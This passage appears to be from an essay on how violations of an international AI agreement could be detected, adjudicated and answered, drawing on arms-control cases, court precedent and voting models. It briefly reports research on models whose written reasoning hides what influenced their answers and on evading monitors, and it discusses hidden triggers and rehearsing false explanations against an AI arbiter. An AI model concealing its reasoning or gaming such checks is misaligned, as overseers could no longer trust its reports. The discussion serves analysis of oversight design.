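Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament then repealed that rule, and courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence about Horizon's faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in November 2010 after her conviction for stealing £74,000. Her lawyers had asked for more of the system's data, but judges let the trial go ahead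 without it. Shortly before the trial, Post Office lawyers received a note on a Horizon fault that had put branch accounts out of balance, but the defence never saw it.

More than 500 branch operators brought a civil case, and in December 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its faults could create false shortfalls. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely without the operator knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

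Horizon was right most of the time, which made the presumption seem reasonable. But if a fault created a false shortfall at one branch in a thousand each year, a network of 12,000 branches would have about 12 innocent suspects annually. A court that saw only those suspects would learn nothing from Horizon's accuracy elsewhere. The Court of Appeal put most of the blame on the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose what it knew. The presumption made those failures harder to expose, because defendants needed evidence of a fault to challenge it and could not get any without the Post Office's help.

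### Running the check again

If State B has committed to its records, reviewers can confirm that the inspector read the right files and repeat the check on another computer. These checks would expose a doctored machine, the wrong software version or an altered record. Similar commitments might have revealed Fujitsu's remote changes to branch accounts.

Cankaya adds a safeguard for reruns on hardware that a party does not trust. A small, simple computer sends the inputs to a fast, untrusted one but withholds the answer that the other side claimed. The fast computer cannot copy that answer to fake a match, so it has to run the computation.

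But a rerun mainly tests the calculation, because the same model would probably repeat any misjudgement.

### An inspector from each side

State B could build its own inspector and run it on the same records. A hidden trigger in State A's model would not affect State B's inspector, and State B's engineers would know how they had trained it.

State B has a strong incentive to build an inspector that finds nothing, so requiring both inspectors to agree on a verdict would give it a veto. The parties would instead have to measure how well each inspector performs and weigh its answers accordingly. Suppose State A's inspector flags 95 per cent of violations and 10 per cent of innocent cases, while State B's flags 60 per cent and 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, which may not be true of models with similar training, both inspectors are 570 times as likely to flag a violation as an innocent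 case. State A's inspector is only about four times as likely to be the only one to flag a violation as to be the only one to flag an innocent case, which justifies asking for more records but not a penalty.

### Blind trials

A neutral team could measure such rates by mixing known violations and known innocent cases into the records without telling the inspectors' builders which were which. Yan and Glaser describe a blind experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which an instrument correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. The result is encouraging, but 16 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 17 per cent. Software can process far more cases than a radiation detector can. If it flagged none of 3,000 innocent cases, its false alarm rate would be below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

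A trial can also address the particular accusation. Suppose the inspector flags 95 per cent of forbidden runs, but also 30 of 200 permitted adjustments like the one State B says it made, or 15 per cent. A flag is then only about six times as likely for a forbidden run as for a permitted adjustment, which is weak evidence if violations are rare. State B could make this argument without knowing how the model works.

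The results hold only for cases like those in the trial, so the trial should include hard ones. State A's engineers could write the violations, and State B's could write innocent cases that look guilty. Each side would look for what the other had overlooked. The states would also have to repeat the trial after every major software update, since the old model's error rate is weak evidence of the new one's.

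### Showing the evidence to a few people

When the evidence is secret, State A could disclose it in stages. It might first tell State B the site, the date and the rule at issue, then show the records to a small panel that both governments have cleared. If the records are not enough, State A could let the panel question engineers.

State B might still be unable to defend itself, because the panel would not know which questions to ask. British courts have faced this problem in national security cases, where a cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence but generally may not discuss it with the accused afterwards. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that the accused must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. For the three files, that would mean telling State B which traffic the inspector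 flagged and why it looked suspicious, even if State A kept an informant's name secret. The arrangement also needs a panel that both rivals trust.

### What a zero-knowledge proof can show

Cryptographers have extended the tunnel idea to computer programs. State B could prove that an agreed inspector returned "no violation" when run on the records State B had committed to, without any foreign computer having to read them. Cankaya suggests that these proofs could replace the secure evaluation environment once they become efficient enough.

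Zero-knowledge proofs are already usable for small samples. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Three thousand such proofs would occupy 28 chips for a day, and longer records would take more time. Current systems also usually require the model's architecture to be public, and nobody has yet shown how to efficiently reproduce a chip's exact rounding inside a proof.

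Faster proofs would still not make the inspector's judgement more accurate. If a model wrongly flags 15 per cent of permitted adjustments, a cryptographic proof that it flagged State B's adjustment does not make the flag any less likely to be false. A proof about the committed records also cannot show that State B recorded all its work.

### Do a model's reasons explain its answer?

An inspector built on a language model can write out its reasons for a flag, and State B could respond to them as it would to a human inspector's. This would help only if those reasons actually produced the flag.

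In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They added hints to the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader could not have known from the reasoning what had changed the answer.

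Other results are more encouraging. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a hint is too easy a test, because a model can use it without working anything out. On tasks hard enough to need written steps, models struggled to hide what they were doing. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Newer models have since overtaken those used in all these experiments.

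Comparing the three files number by number takes many steps, so the inspector's written reasoning would probably show how it did so. Deciding whether State B's explanation sounds believable is closer to a snap judgement, and the operator's name or comments in Chinese might sway the inspector without it mentioning either. Researchers cannot yet settle whether this happened by looking inside the model. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) notes that attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks have yet to produce findings that the field widely accepts.

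State B could test for such influences. Reviewers would make copies of the record that differed only in the suspected detail and run the inspector on each version many times. If it flagged a violation in 60 of 100 runs under State B's name and 20 of 100 under an invented one, the name would be affecting the result, even if the inspector's written reasons didn't mention it. The test can find only influences that somebody thinks to check.

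### What a party should be able to demand

Before signing, each party should be able to take part in blind trials of the inspector and see the data behind every threshold. FIS could not adequately defend such data in Veerpalu's case. Each party should also have continuing access to a log of known faults and software changes, which Misra's lawyers needed and did not get. If the other side wants to keep some tests secret, a neutral reviewer should hold hashes of them from the start.

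After an AI inspector flags a violation, the accused should learn which records are in question, which rule they may break and what result would have cleared them. The accused should be able to have the check rerun, submit its own inspector's result, and ask for the original inspector to be tested on innocent cases that resemble the one in dispute. A named person should then have to explain in writing why the evidence as a whole shows a violation, without presuming that the original inspector was right.

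A guilty State B could use any of these rights to stall, so each needs a deadline. State A should be able to ask for a pause in the disputed work in the meantime. State A may refuse a demand, for instance if answering it would expose an informant. In that case the flag could still justify a request for records or a visit, but it should not be enough for a penalty.

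## Who decides whether there was a violation

Inspectors and reviewers can report what they found in the three files, but someone must still decide whether State B broke the agreement. That requires deciding what the chips computed, whether the rules allowed it, and whether State B's government is responsible for it. The agreement could leave the verdict to the two states meeting in a commission, to each state separately, to technical staff, to a council of member states, to judges, or to a rule or AI system that both sides accepted in advance.

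### The two parties together

A joint commission lets rivals discuss a problem quietly, through officials who know the equipment and have an interest in preserving the treaty. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) credits such commissions with technical solutions that made it easier to settle more serious disputes. But a commission can reach a verdict only if both sides agree to it, so the accused side can always block one.

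The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and set up a Special Verification Commission to handle disputes. In 2013 the United States told Russia it suspected that a new Russian cruise missile violated the ban, and it made the charge public a year later. The commission met in November 2016 for the first time in 13 years (Reif, 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*). Both sides raised complaints but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

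At another session in December 2017, the United States reportedly named the missile's serial number and the date and place of a launch. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Russia replied that the treaty allowed the tests. Russia cited a clause that lets a country test a cruise missile from a fixed land launcher if it does not intend to use the missile from the ground.

*US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*, by Topychkanov, Kile and Davis, describes how the US director of national intelligence explained the alleged violation in November 2018. He said Russia had flown its 9M729 missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then for shorter distances from a mobile one. Each kind of test was legal alone, but together they could produce a forbidden missile. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if a developer divided a training run into permitted pieces.

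Russia made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Eastern Europe could fire banned cruise missiles. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, the United States published no evidence of the alleged violation, and the commission had no neutral member to weigh secret intelligence against a denial. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend because a display could not show how far the missile flew. It left the treaty that August.

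In October 2025, a 9M729 that Russia fired at Ukraine flew more than 1,200 kilometres, according to a military source quoted in Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). The Moscow Times' *Kyiv says Russia using missile that sank INF Treaty against Ukraine* (2025) adds that analysts had reviewed images of debris marked with the missile's designation. This supports the American charge but doesn't prove it, because the source is unnamed and Russia had six years after the treaty ended to modify the missile.

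UNIDIR concludes that success in these commissions often depends more on how committed the parties are to arms control than on technical questions. For example, Soviet officials denied for years that a radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, then admitted in 1989 that it did. The radar had not changed, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted better relations with Washington.

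### Each state for itself

The nuclear test-ban treaty leaves the verdict to each member state, so members don't have to agree on one. Under the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023), 321 monitoring stations would send readings to an international data centre. The centre lists the events it detects, with their estimated size, location and uncertainty, but "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" remain with the member states.

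Besides forwarding data, the centre screens out events that look natural or resemble ordinary industrial blasts, and scores how well each event fits the screening criteria. A government can ask the centre to apply the government's own criteria instead, or to install the government's own software. It can also ask for expert help with a particular event. The resulting analysis counts as that government's product, but every member can see it.

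Under this arrangement, no country has to give up sovereignty, and a small country gets the same readings as a great power. The data centre also never has to accuse anyone, because it only identifies the events that look innocent and leaves the rest unexplained. The technical staff of an AI agreement could do the same with flags by publishing how closely each one matched known permitted work.

This approach still lets governments read the same data and reach the conclusions that suit them, as the United States and China did over the 2020 event near Lop Nor. Equal access would also be less useful in an AI agreement. Any seismologist can reanalyse a seismogram, but a third country could not recover the original data from State B's hashes and would have to trust someone who had seen it.

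### A technical secretariat

A permanent technical staff can apply the same methods to every country and keep its experts between disputes. The Uppsala researchers found that negotiators have preferred to have institutions, rather than rival governments, carry out hostile inspections. But the staff's findings bind only those who accept them.

After the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, an OPCW fact-finding team took samples, studied two gas cylinders and interviewed witnesses. It reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The team had no authority to say who. An earlier UN-OPCW body could name culprits and had blamed Syria for a sarin attack in 2017, but Russia had vetoed the renewal of its mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let its own staff identify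 those responsible. A new team concluded in January 2023 that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders on two apartment buildings, killing 43 people.

Russia said the attack in Douma had been staged. Within weeks, it brought witnesses to The Hague who denied that the attack had happened. It later emphasized a leaked assessment by an OPCW inspector, who thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. An OPCW inquiry concluded that he and another dissenting inspector had not seen all the evidence. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma said that officials had pressed them to deny the attack.

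The evidence against Syria is strong, but the secretariat handled the disagreement among its staff badly. Specialists often disagree about difficult cases, and when a single agreed report leaves the disagreement out, a later leak looks like proof of a cover-up. An AI secretariat should publish the dissenting view and explain why it rejected that view. Doing so in the Syrian case would not have persuaded Russia, Syria's ally, but it would have given Russia less to use in persuading others.

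### A council of states

A council can give a finding political force, because its members control trade, aid and diplomatic support that the accused country may want to keep. At the IAEA, staff report what they found, and the 35 member states on the Board of Governors vote on whether the country has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. If the board finds that it has, it reports the non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

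By November 2003 the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had reported that Iran had broken its obligations over many years by hiding enrichment and other nuclear work. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, and the IAEA's board criticised Iran without formally finding non-compliance. The board made that finding only in September 2005, nearly two years after the breaches were reported, when Iran had resumed some of the work it had suspended. The vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions.

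In 2004 the board also considered South Korea, whose scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and separated a little plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. There were good reasons to treat South Korea differently from Iran, since its experiments were small and its government cooperated. But the board had no written test for how large or deliberate a breach must be to count as non-compliance, so Iran could say it was being punished for its politics.

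A council may delay a verdict because its members want something else from the accused. This is sometimes wise. If State B has offered to shut the disputed site, a formal condemnation might end the talks. But trading verdicts for concessions also teaches governments that they can use violations to bargain.

### Article XI of the MIRI draft

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council modeled on the IAEA's board decides whether there was a violation. Under Article XI, a party with a concern notifies the other party, the treaty's technical staff and the council. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to adjudicate. The council may then order more documents, hold closed technical sessions,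 or consider a challenge inspection before deciding.

The deadlines cover only the opening exchange, and Article XI sets none for the council's decision. The procedure could still work when a third country is accused. But the consensus rule that lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites appears to cover verdicts too. If so, and China accused the United States, the United States could use all the time each deadline allows, attend every technical session and still block the verdict by voting no.

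The same rule protects a member that retaliates without good cause. If China attacked an American data centre under Article XII, the council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but a ruling against China would need China's vote. In a dispute between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, the draft would therefore produce no verdict on the alleged violation or the response to it.

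In practice, each side would judge for itself. Under the draft, each would run its own verification effort, and the technical staff would have to share all their information with both. Each could reach a well-informed conclusion, but if they disagreed, nobody else would have the authority to decide who was right.

If the accused could not vote, the accuser would be the sole judge. Enlarging the council would help more, if the accused and the accuser both stood aside and the remaining members could decide by majority. A smaller change would be to state that no member can veto a technical finding. The draft gives each member a veto over "decisions" by the technical staff, but it doesn't make clear whether a report of what happened counts as a decision.

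### How reliable is a vote?

A council that votes on a violation resembles a detector. It can miss a real breach or condemn an innocent state, and the voting rule changes both rates. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, uses this idea to study alliances that must decide together whether to retaliate. If each of *n* members recognises a real attack with probability *p*, and retaliation needs *k* votes, the chance of retaliation is

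*R* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. Replacing *p* with *q*, the chance that a member wrongly sees an attack, gives the chance of retaliating by mistake.

Aambø compared seven ways of dividing votes among four members, under 14 assumptions about how well each member judged. Equal votes did best on average and a single decider did worst. The best threshold for equal votes was usually two out of four.

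The same formula can describe a council of nine that judges alleged violations. Suppose each member recognises 80 per cent of real violations and wrongly sees a violation in 10 per cent of cases where there is none. The table shows how the council performs when some members vote by allegiance.

| Members' behaviour and votes needed | Real violations detected | Compliant states condemned |
|---|---|---|
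| All judge honestly, five votes | 98% | 0.1% |
| All judge honestly, nine votes | 13% | One in a billion |
| Four always back the accused, five votes | 33% | 0.001% |
| Four always back the accuser, five votes | More than 99.9% | 41% |
| Two always back each side, five votes | 94% | 0.9% |

A majority vote of honest members is far more accurate than any one member's judgment. On a council of nine, four members loyal to the accused state undo this advantage, because the other five must then be unanimous to find a violation. Four members loyal to the accuser do even more harm to an innocent state, because a single honest member's mistake is then enough to convict it. Equal numbers of partisans on each side do little damage, which is a reason to balance a council if negotiators cannot keep partisans off it.

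Allegiance also affects deterrence. In Aambø's model, an adversary attacks if *R* is below *B*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is its gain if nobody retaliates and *C* is its loss if someone does. If we apply this to violations already before the council, the honest majority deters any state whose gain would be less than 50 times its loss. When four members always back the accused, the council deters only states whose gain would be less than half their loss.

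These calculations assume that members make independent mistakes, which Aambø calls highly unlikely. Members of an AI council would mostly read the same technical report. Suppose each member still condemns 10 per cent of innocent states, but half of those errors come from reports that mislead every member. The council would then condemn about 5 per cent of innocent states, more than fifty times the rate in the table's first row. Adding members would hardly reduce that rate, but adding a second technical team might.

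### A court or arbitral panel

Judges hear both sides, give reasons and apply the same interpretation in the next case. They are most useful when a dispute is about what a rule means. The test-ban treaty allows its council, with authorisation from the UN General Assembly, to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on a legal question. An AI agreement could use a similar procedure to ask whether three linked training runs count as one, ideally before anyone is accused of splitting a run.

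Great powers have often rejected court judgments once a dispute had begun. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984 for supporting rebels and mining its harbours. The United States withdrew after the court decided it had jurisdiction, and rejected the 1986 judgment against it. China refused to take part when the Philippines brought an arbitration over the South China Sea in 2013, and called the 2016 award null and void. The United States and China are the two states that would start the MIRI council.

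Courts are also slow. The South China Sea arbitration took three and a half years, while in Gan's model of an AI pause, the follower could overtake the leader in one year. A panel would need the power to order a temporary halt to the disputed work within days, as courts do with injunctions. It could hear the full case afterwards.

### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

The accuser normally bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In an AI dispute, the accused would then benefit from destroying records. If the accused had to prove its innocence instead, it would be punished for losing records by accident.

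In its first case, decided in 1949, the International Court of Justice left the burden of proof on the accuser but let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because the accused state's control of its territory kept the accuser from getting direct evidence. In 1946 two British warships had struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors had died. Britain had no direct proof of who had laid the mines or that Albania had known about them. Naval experts visited the coast and concluded that Albanian lookouts must have seen anyone laying mines. The court found Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

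An AI agreement could divide the burden in a similar way. State A would first have to show a reviewed finding that matched the hashes. State B would then have to produce the originals, and the decider could draw an inference if it failed to do so. State A would still have to prove the violation as a whole. How much missing records prove depends on how often honest operators lose them. If a guilty state would withhold the records 60 per cent of the time and an innocent one would lose them 2 per cent of the time, their absence should raise a 5 per cent suspicion to 61 per cent. If innocent operators lost them 20 per cent of the time, it should raise the suspicion only to 14 per cent.

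The standard of proof is how sure the decider has to be. Suppose wrongly condemning a compliant state does harm *F* and failing to condemn a real violator does harm *M*. The decider should find a violation only if its probability is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the verdict would bring severe sanctions, *F* might be nine times *M*, which makes the standard 90 per cent. If it would only add monitoring equipment at one site, *M* might be three times *F*, which makes the standard 25 per cent. Because these standards are so far apart, a single verdict of "violation" cannot serve both purposes well.

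The institutions above have used different standards of proof. The OPCW's Douma teams looked for "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than in a criminal trial, while the International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges. The same evidence could meet the first standard and fail the second, and each side would cite the one that favored it. Negotiators should agree on the standard of proof for each possible consequence before anyone is accused.

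They should also avoid requiring both a stricter standard and a supermajority, since both guard against the same error. Suppose a stricter standard makes each member of the nine-member council recognise only 60 per cent of violations, instead of 80. A majority of five would still detect 73 per cent of them. If the treaty also required seven votes, the council would detect only 23 per cent.

### Who appoints the experts

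Whoever chooses the experts can influence the verdict without having a vote. In arbitration, each side commonly appoints one member of a three-person panel, and the two sides or an outsider choose the chair. If the appointees always support the side that appointed them, the chair decides alone, and the panel is no more accurate than one person. On a panel of five with three neutral members, at least two of those three would have to agree on the verdict. If they judged as well as the council members in the earlier example, the panel would detect 90 per cent of violations and condemn about 3 per cent of compliant states, compared with 80 and 10 per cent for the chair alone.

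The agreement also needs somebody to make appointments when a party refuses. In the South China Sea case, the Philippines chose one arbitrator and China declined to choose any, so the president of the law of the sea tribunal appointed the other four. The World Trade Organization had no such backup for its seven-member appeals body. The United States blocked appointments, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear a case.

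The test-ban treaty has states raise objections to inspectors before a dispute arises. Member states nominate experts, and each state has 30 days to bar anyone on the initial list from working on its territory. The head of the technical staff then selects the team for a particular inspection, excluding nationals of the accusing and accused states. Under the CTBTO's text, a state can also object to an inspector at other times, but it can't remove anyone from the team once it has received notice of an inspection.

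Neutral AI experts would be harder to find than neutral seismologists. Many of the people who understand large training runs have worked for American or Chinese companies, hold shares in them or hope to be hired by them. Excluding nationals of both countries would remove much of the available experience. A better rule might let these experts write technical analyses, with their interests declared, but keep them off the panel that decides whether there was a violation. Daley suggests a panel trusted by all parties that keeps its methods secret but publishes its conclusions and uncertainty ranges. He also warns that the panel will reassure nobody if the parties distrust how it handles their information or describes its results.

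### A rule accepted in advance

The parties could remove much of the need for judgement by agreeing on a rule that applies whatever the explanation. Anti-doping authorities have such a rule for athletes who must report where testers can find them. Three missed tests or faulty reports within 12 months count as a violation, even if the athlete has never tested positive. An AI agreement could likewise count an operator's third failure to produce originals within a year as a violation, whether the cause was theft, carelessness or fraud.

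Such a rule is quick to apply and requires no proof of intent, but disputes are then about its wording. In 2019 the American anti-doping agency charged the sprinter Christian Coleman with three failures in 12 months, then had to drop the case. Under the rules, a faulty report counted from the start of the quarter it covered, which put the earliest failure outside the period. If two failures a year carry no penalty, State B can also deliberately lose the two records it most wants to hide. The rule would therefore need to limit how much computation a missing record could cover.

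### An AI arbiter

A rule works only for breaches that negotiators foresaw. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI adjudicators that could handle the rest. The parties would agree to use one when they signed their contract, after confirming that it interpreted the terms as they did. In a dispute, the system would collect documents and logs, interview each side privately, simulate a debate between reasonable viewpoints and explain its decision. It could then release money held in escrow or impose a penalty automatically. A party could pay for a more thorough automated review, or pay more to involve human auditors and eventually a court.

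The piece, from the research organisation Forethought, offers design ideas and does not describe a working system. It says that current AI cannot deal with conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the real world, and that the full version would require a degree of neutrality "which isn't attainable today". It suggests starting with low-stakes disputes and running an AI arbiter alongside ordinary arbitrators, whose decisions would remain binding. The same trial would be sensible for an AI agreement, because it would show how often the AI arbiter and a human panel disagreed before either state was bound by the AI's decisions.

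The main attraction of letting an AI decide is that it might take the verdict away from people with an interest in it, which is a serious problem with every other decider. Governments can deter cheating where inspectors can count chips or operations, but somebody still has to judge whether a mismatch in the count is a clerical error or a sign of a secret project. Incentives do much less to keep that judgement honest. An official who negotiated the agreement may not want to find that it has failed, and one who opposed it may be eager to. Either can favour the explanation that suits them without lying, even if the monitoring equipment has worked perfectly.

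An AI arbiter would avoid part of this problem. It has no career to protect, and the parties can test it on thousands of invented cases before they trust it, which they could not do with a human judge. They would also have to choose it before they knew who would accuse whom, when each has some reason to want a fair arbiter. That reason is weaker when the parties differ, because a state with ten times as many data centres as its rival can expect to be accused more often and will prefer an arbiter that requires strong evidence to find a violation.

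Even with an AI arbiter, people with a stake in the outcome would be involved at nearly every other point. They would write the treaty's terms, choose the model, select the test cases, decide which disputes to send to it and supply the evidence. An impartial arbiter could still rule wrongly if State B gave it forged staff emails and a plausible story. After the ruling, State A's leaders would decide whether to respect it. Software updates would reopen the choice of arbiter every few months, and by then each side would know which way the existing one tended to rule.

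If State B had a copy of the arbiter, it could also rehearse against the arbiter, as it could against an inspector. If the arbiter wrongly accepted one false explanation in 1,000, a state that tried 5,000 different ones would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. The parties could reduce this risk by drawing the arbiter at random from several that neither side had been able to run privately, but they would then need a third party to keep those arbiters.

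*Treaty-Following AI* proposes using AI to prevent violations. States would deploy AI agents that follow instructions except where these would break a designated treaty. If State B's training software refused to start a forbidden run, there would be no violation to adjudicate. But State A would have to know that State B was using treaty-following agents everywhere, and the agents would still have to interpret the treaty's vague terms. The article considers special rules of interpretation and arbitral bodies for such treaties, so someone would still have to settle what the text means.

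### Dividing the verdict

None of these deciders is well suited to the whole question of whether State B broke the agreement, but most are suited to part of it. Technical experts can say whether the three files came from a run of more than 10²³ operations, and how sure they are. Judges, or a standing panel of lawyers and engineers, can say whether the treaty's term "post-training" covers what State B did. A fixed rule in the treaty can settle whether State B's government is answerable for a company that hid the work. If the answer depended on proof that the government knew, a government could escape responsibility by not asking. An AI arbiter could draft an answer to each question, and the human panels could check the drafts and record where they departed from them.

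The governments would still decide what to do next. A great power could accept this arrangement more easily than a binding court, because it would give up its veto over the statement of facts but keep control of its own response. It might still reject the findings, as Russia did over Douma. But if the experts' answers were published separately, with their uncertainties and dissents, a state that rejected the outcome would have to say which answer it disputed, and other governments could ask it for the records that would settle the point.

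## Acting on a verdict and correcting a wrong one

State A will seldom be certain that experts and judges ruled correctly on State B's three files, and it may have to respond before anyone has ruled. How sure it should be before responding depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

The formula for the standard of proof also applies to responses, with *F* now the cost of acting against a compliant state and *M* the cost of failing to act against a violator. If the probability of a violation is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and holding back has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore better when

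*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *M* is 100, extra monitoring that causes a loss of 1 if mistaken makes sense once the chance of a violation passes about 1 per cent, but an attack that causes a loss of 400 if mistaken makes sense only above 80 per cent.

### A ladder of responses

The table applies the rule to six responses, with *M* at 100 throughout. The costs are invented, so the order matters more than the numbers.

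| Response | Cost if State B complied | Chance of a violation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Order to preserve evidence | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Added monitoring | 1 | 1% |
| Suspended workload | 5 | 5% |
| Sanctions | 100 | 50% |
| Force | 400 | 80% |

The table assumes that each response would prevent the whole loss of 100, which overstates the effect of the mild ones. If added monitoring would prevent only a tenth of the loss, it is justified only when the chance of a violation is at least 9 per cent. State A should also be surer of a violation before using force if milder measures are available. Suppose monitoring and a suspension together would cause a loss of 6 if State B is innocent and prevent 80 of the 100 if it is guilty. An attack could then prevent only another 20, but would cause an extra loss of 394 if State B is innocent, so State A should be about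 95 per cent sure of a violation before attacking.

This calculation is still needed when a detector has its own threshold. Kimpson and colleagues fixed their power meter's false alarm rate at 1 per cent for each five-minute window, regardless of the consequences of responding to a flag. If one window in a thousand contained forbidden training and the meter caught 96 per cent of those windows, a flag would have about a 9 per cent chance of being right. According to the table, that is high enough to justify added monitoring but far too low for sanctions.

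Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, members should start with the mildest step, clarification, whenever possible, but they keep the right to request an inspection. According to Open Nuclear Network (2024), clarification has received far less attention than the treaty's monitoring stations and inspections.

*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, sets out escalating responses for a system whose performance keeps drifting from its certified level. The certifier first limits the system to lower-risk uses and retests it at once. If the drift continues, the certifier suspends the authorisation during an investigation. It revokes the authorisation only if the retest shows that nothing short of retraining or a hardware change would help. The certifier can take these steps because it controls the authorisation. State A has no such power over State B unless their agreement creates it,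 so Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on consequences such as enhanced inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access.

### What the MIRI draft allows

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers two routes to a response. Under Article XI, paragraph 3, the Executive Council must first determine that there was a violation. It can then require more monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions" under Article XII.

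Article XI requires too strong a finding for added monitoring. The required finding is the same one that can lead to sanctions and force, but monitoring is a small enough burden to order on a weak suspicion. Negotiators could instead let the treaty's technical staff order State B to preserve records and accept extra monitors before there is a verdict.

Article XII of the draft treaty lets a party use sabotage or force without a finding, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. The party needs "credible evidence" that a state is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, except in emergencies.

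Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for letting a state act before a ruling. AI development may move too fast to wait for one, and no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They prefer to put the threat of attack in writing, so that a would-be violator knows what to expect, and to attach conditions to it. An attacker must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop.

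Those conditions do little to protect a state that has done nothing wrong. Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence, so State A would need credible evidence only of the size of State B's run. If the three files suggested an adjustment of more than 10²³ operations, State A could attack before anyone discovered that the true figure was 4 × 10¹⁹. The parties also promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the article's requirements, and an attack based on credible but mistaken evidence might meet them. The attack must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, when the target gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. None of these conditions mentions a discovery that the forbidden activity never happened.

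Because any party may act alone, the most easily convinced one decides. Suppose five states could mount an attack and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly believing the evidence. The chance that at least one would do so is 23 per cent, but if two had to agree, the risk would fall to about 2 per cent. Requiring two states to agree would seldom protect a real violator. If each state recognised 80 per cent of real projects, at least two of the five would do so 99 per cent of the time. The results are worse in Aambø's model, where members' judgement varies more. On average, a four-member alliance that needed two votes retaliated against 92 per cent of real attacks, but also in 12 per cent of cases where there had been no attack.

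Scher and colleagues would probably object that *M* is far larger than 100, since they believe superintelligence could kill everyone. If *M* were 10,000, an attack with a cost of 400 would make sense at a 4 per cent chance of a violation, and a single unreviewed flag could be enough to justify it. But *M* is the expected loss from one violation, and few violations would lead directly to superintelligence. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and DeepSeek had already used about four times that much to train R1. If one violation in a hundred led to a loss of 10,000, *M* would again be 100 and the threshold 80 per cent. One in a hundred could be too low, because nobody knows how large a run has to be to be dangerous, and better methods keep producing more capable models from runs of the same size.

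*F* is just as uncertain, and 400 may be far too low for an attack on a nuclear power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats escalation as a serious drawback of deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage. Such threats also fail if the people running a project don't know about them or don't believe them. However, the paper argues that an unrestrained AI race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and does not settle which risk is greater.

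### Speed against accuracy

A quick response limits a real violator's head start but leaves reviewers less time to find a mistake in the verdict. In Gan's model of a pause, the time available to respond shrinks as both sides add chips. Review can be slow. A panel took until November 1997 to rule out a Russian nuclear test that CIA analysts had reported in August, and the invasion of Iraq began before inspectors had finished.

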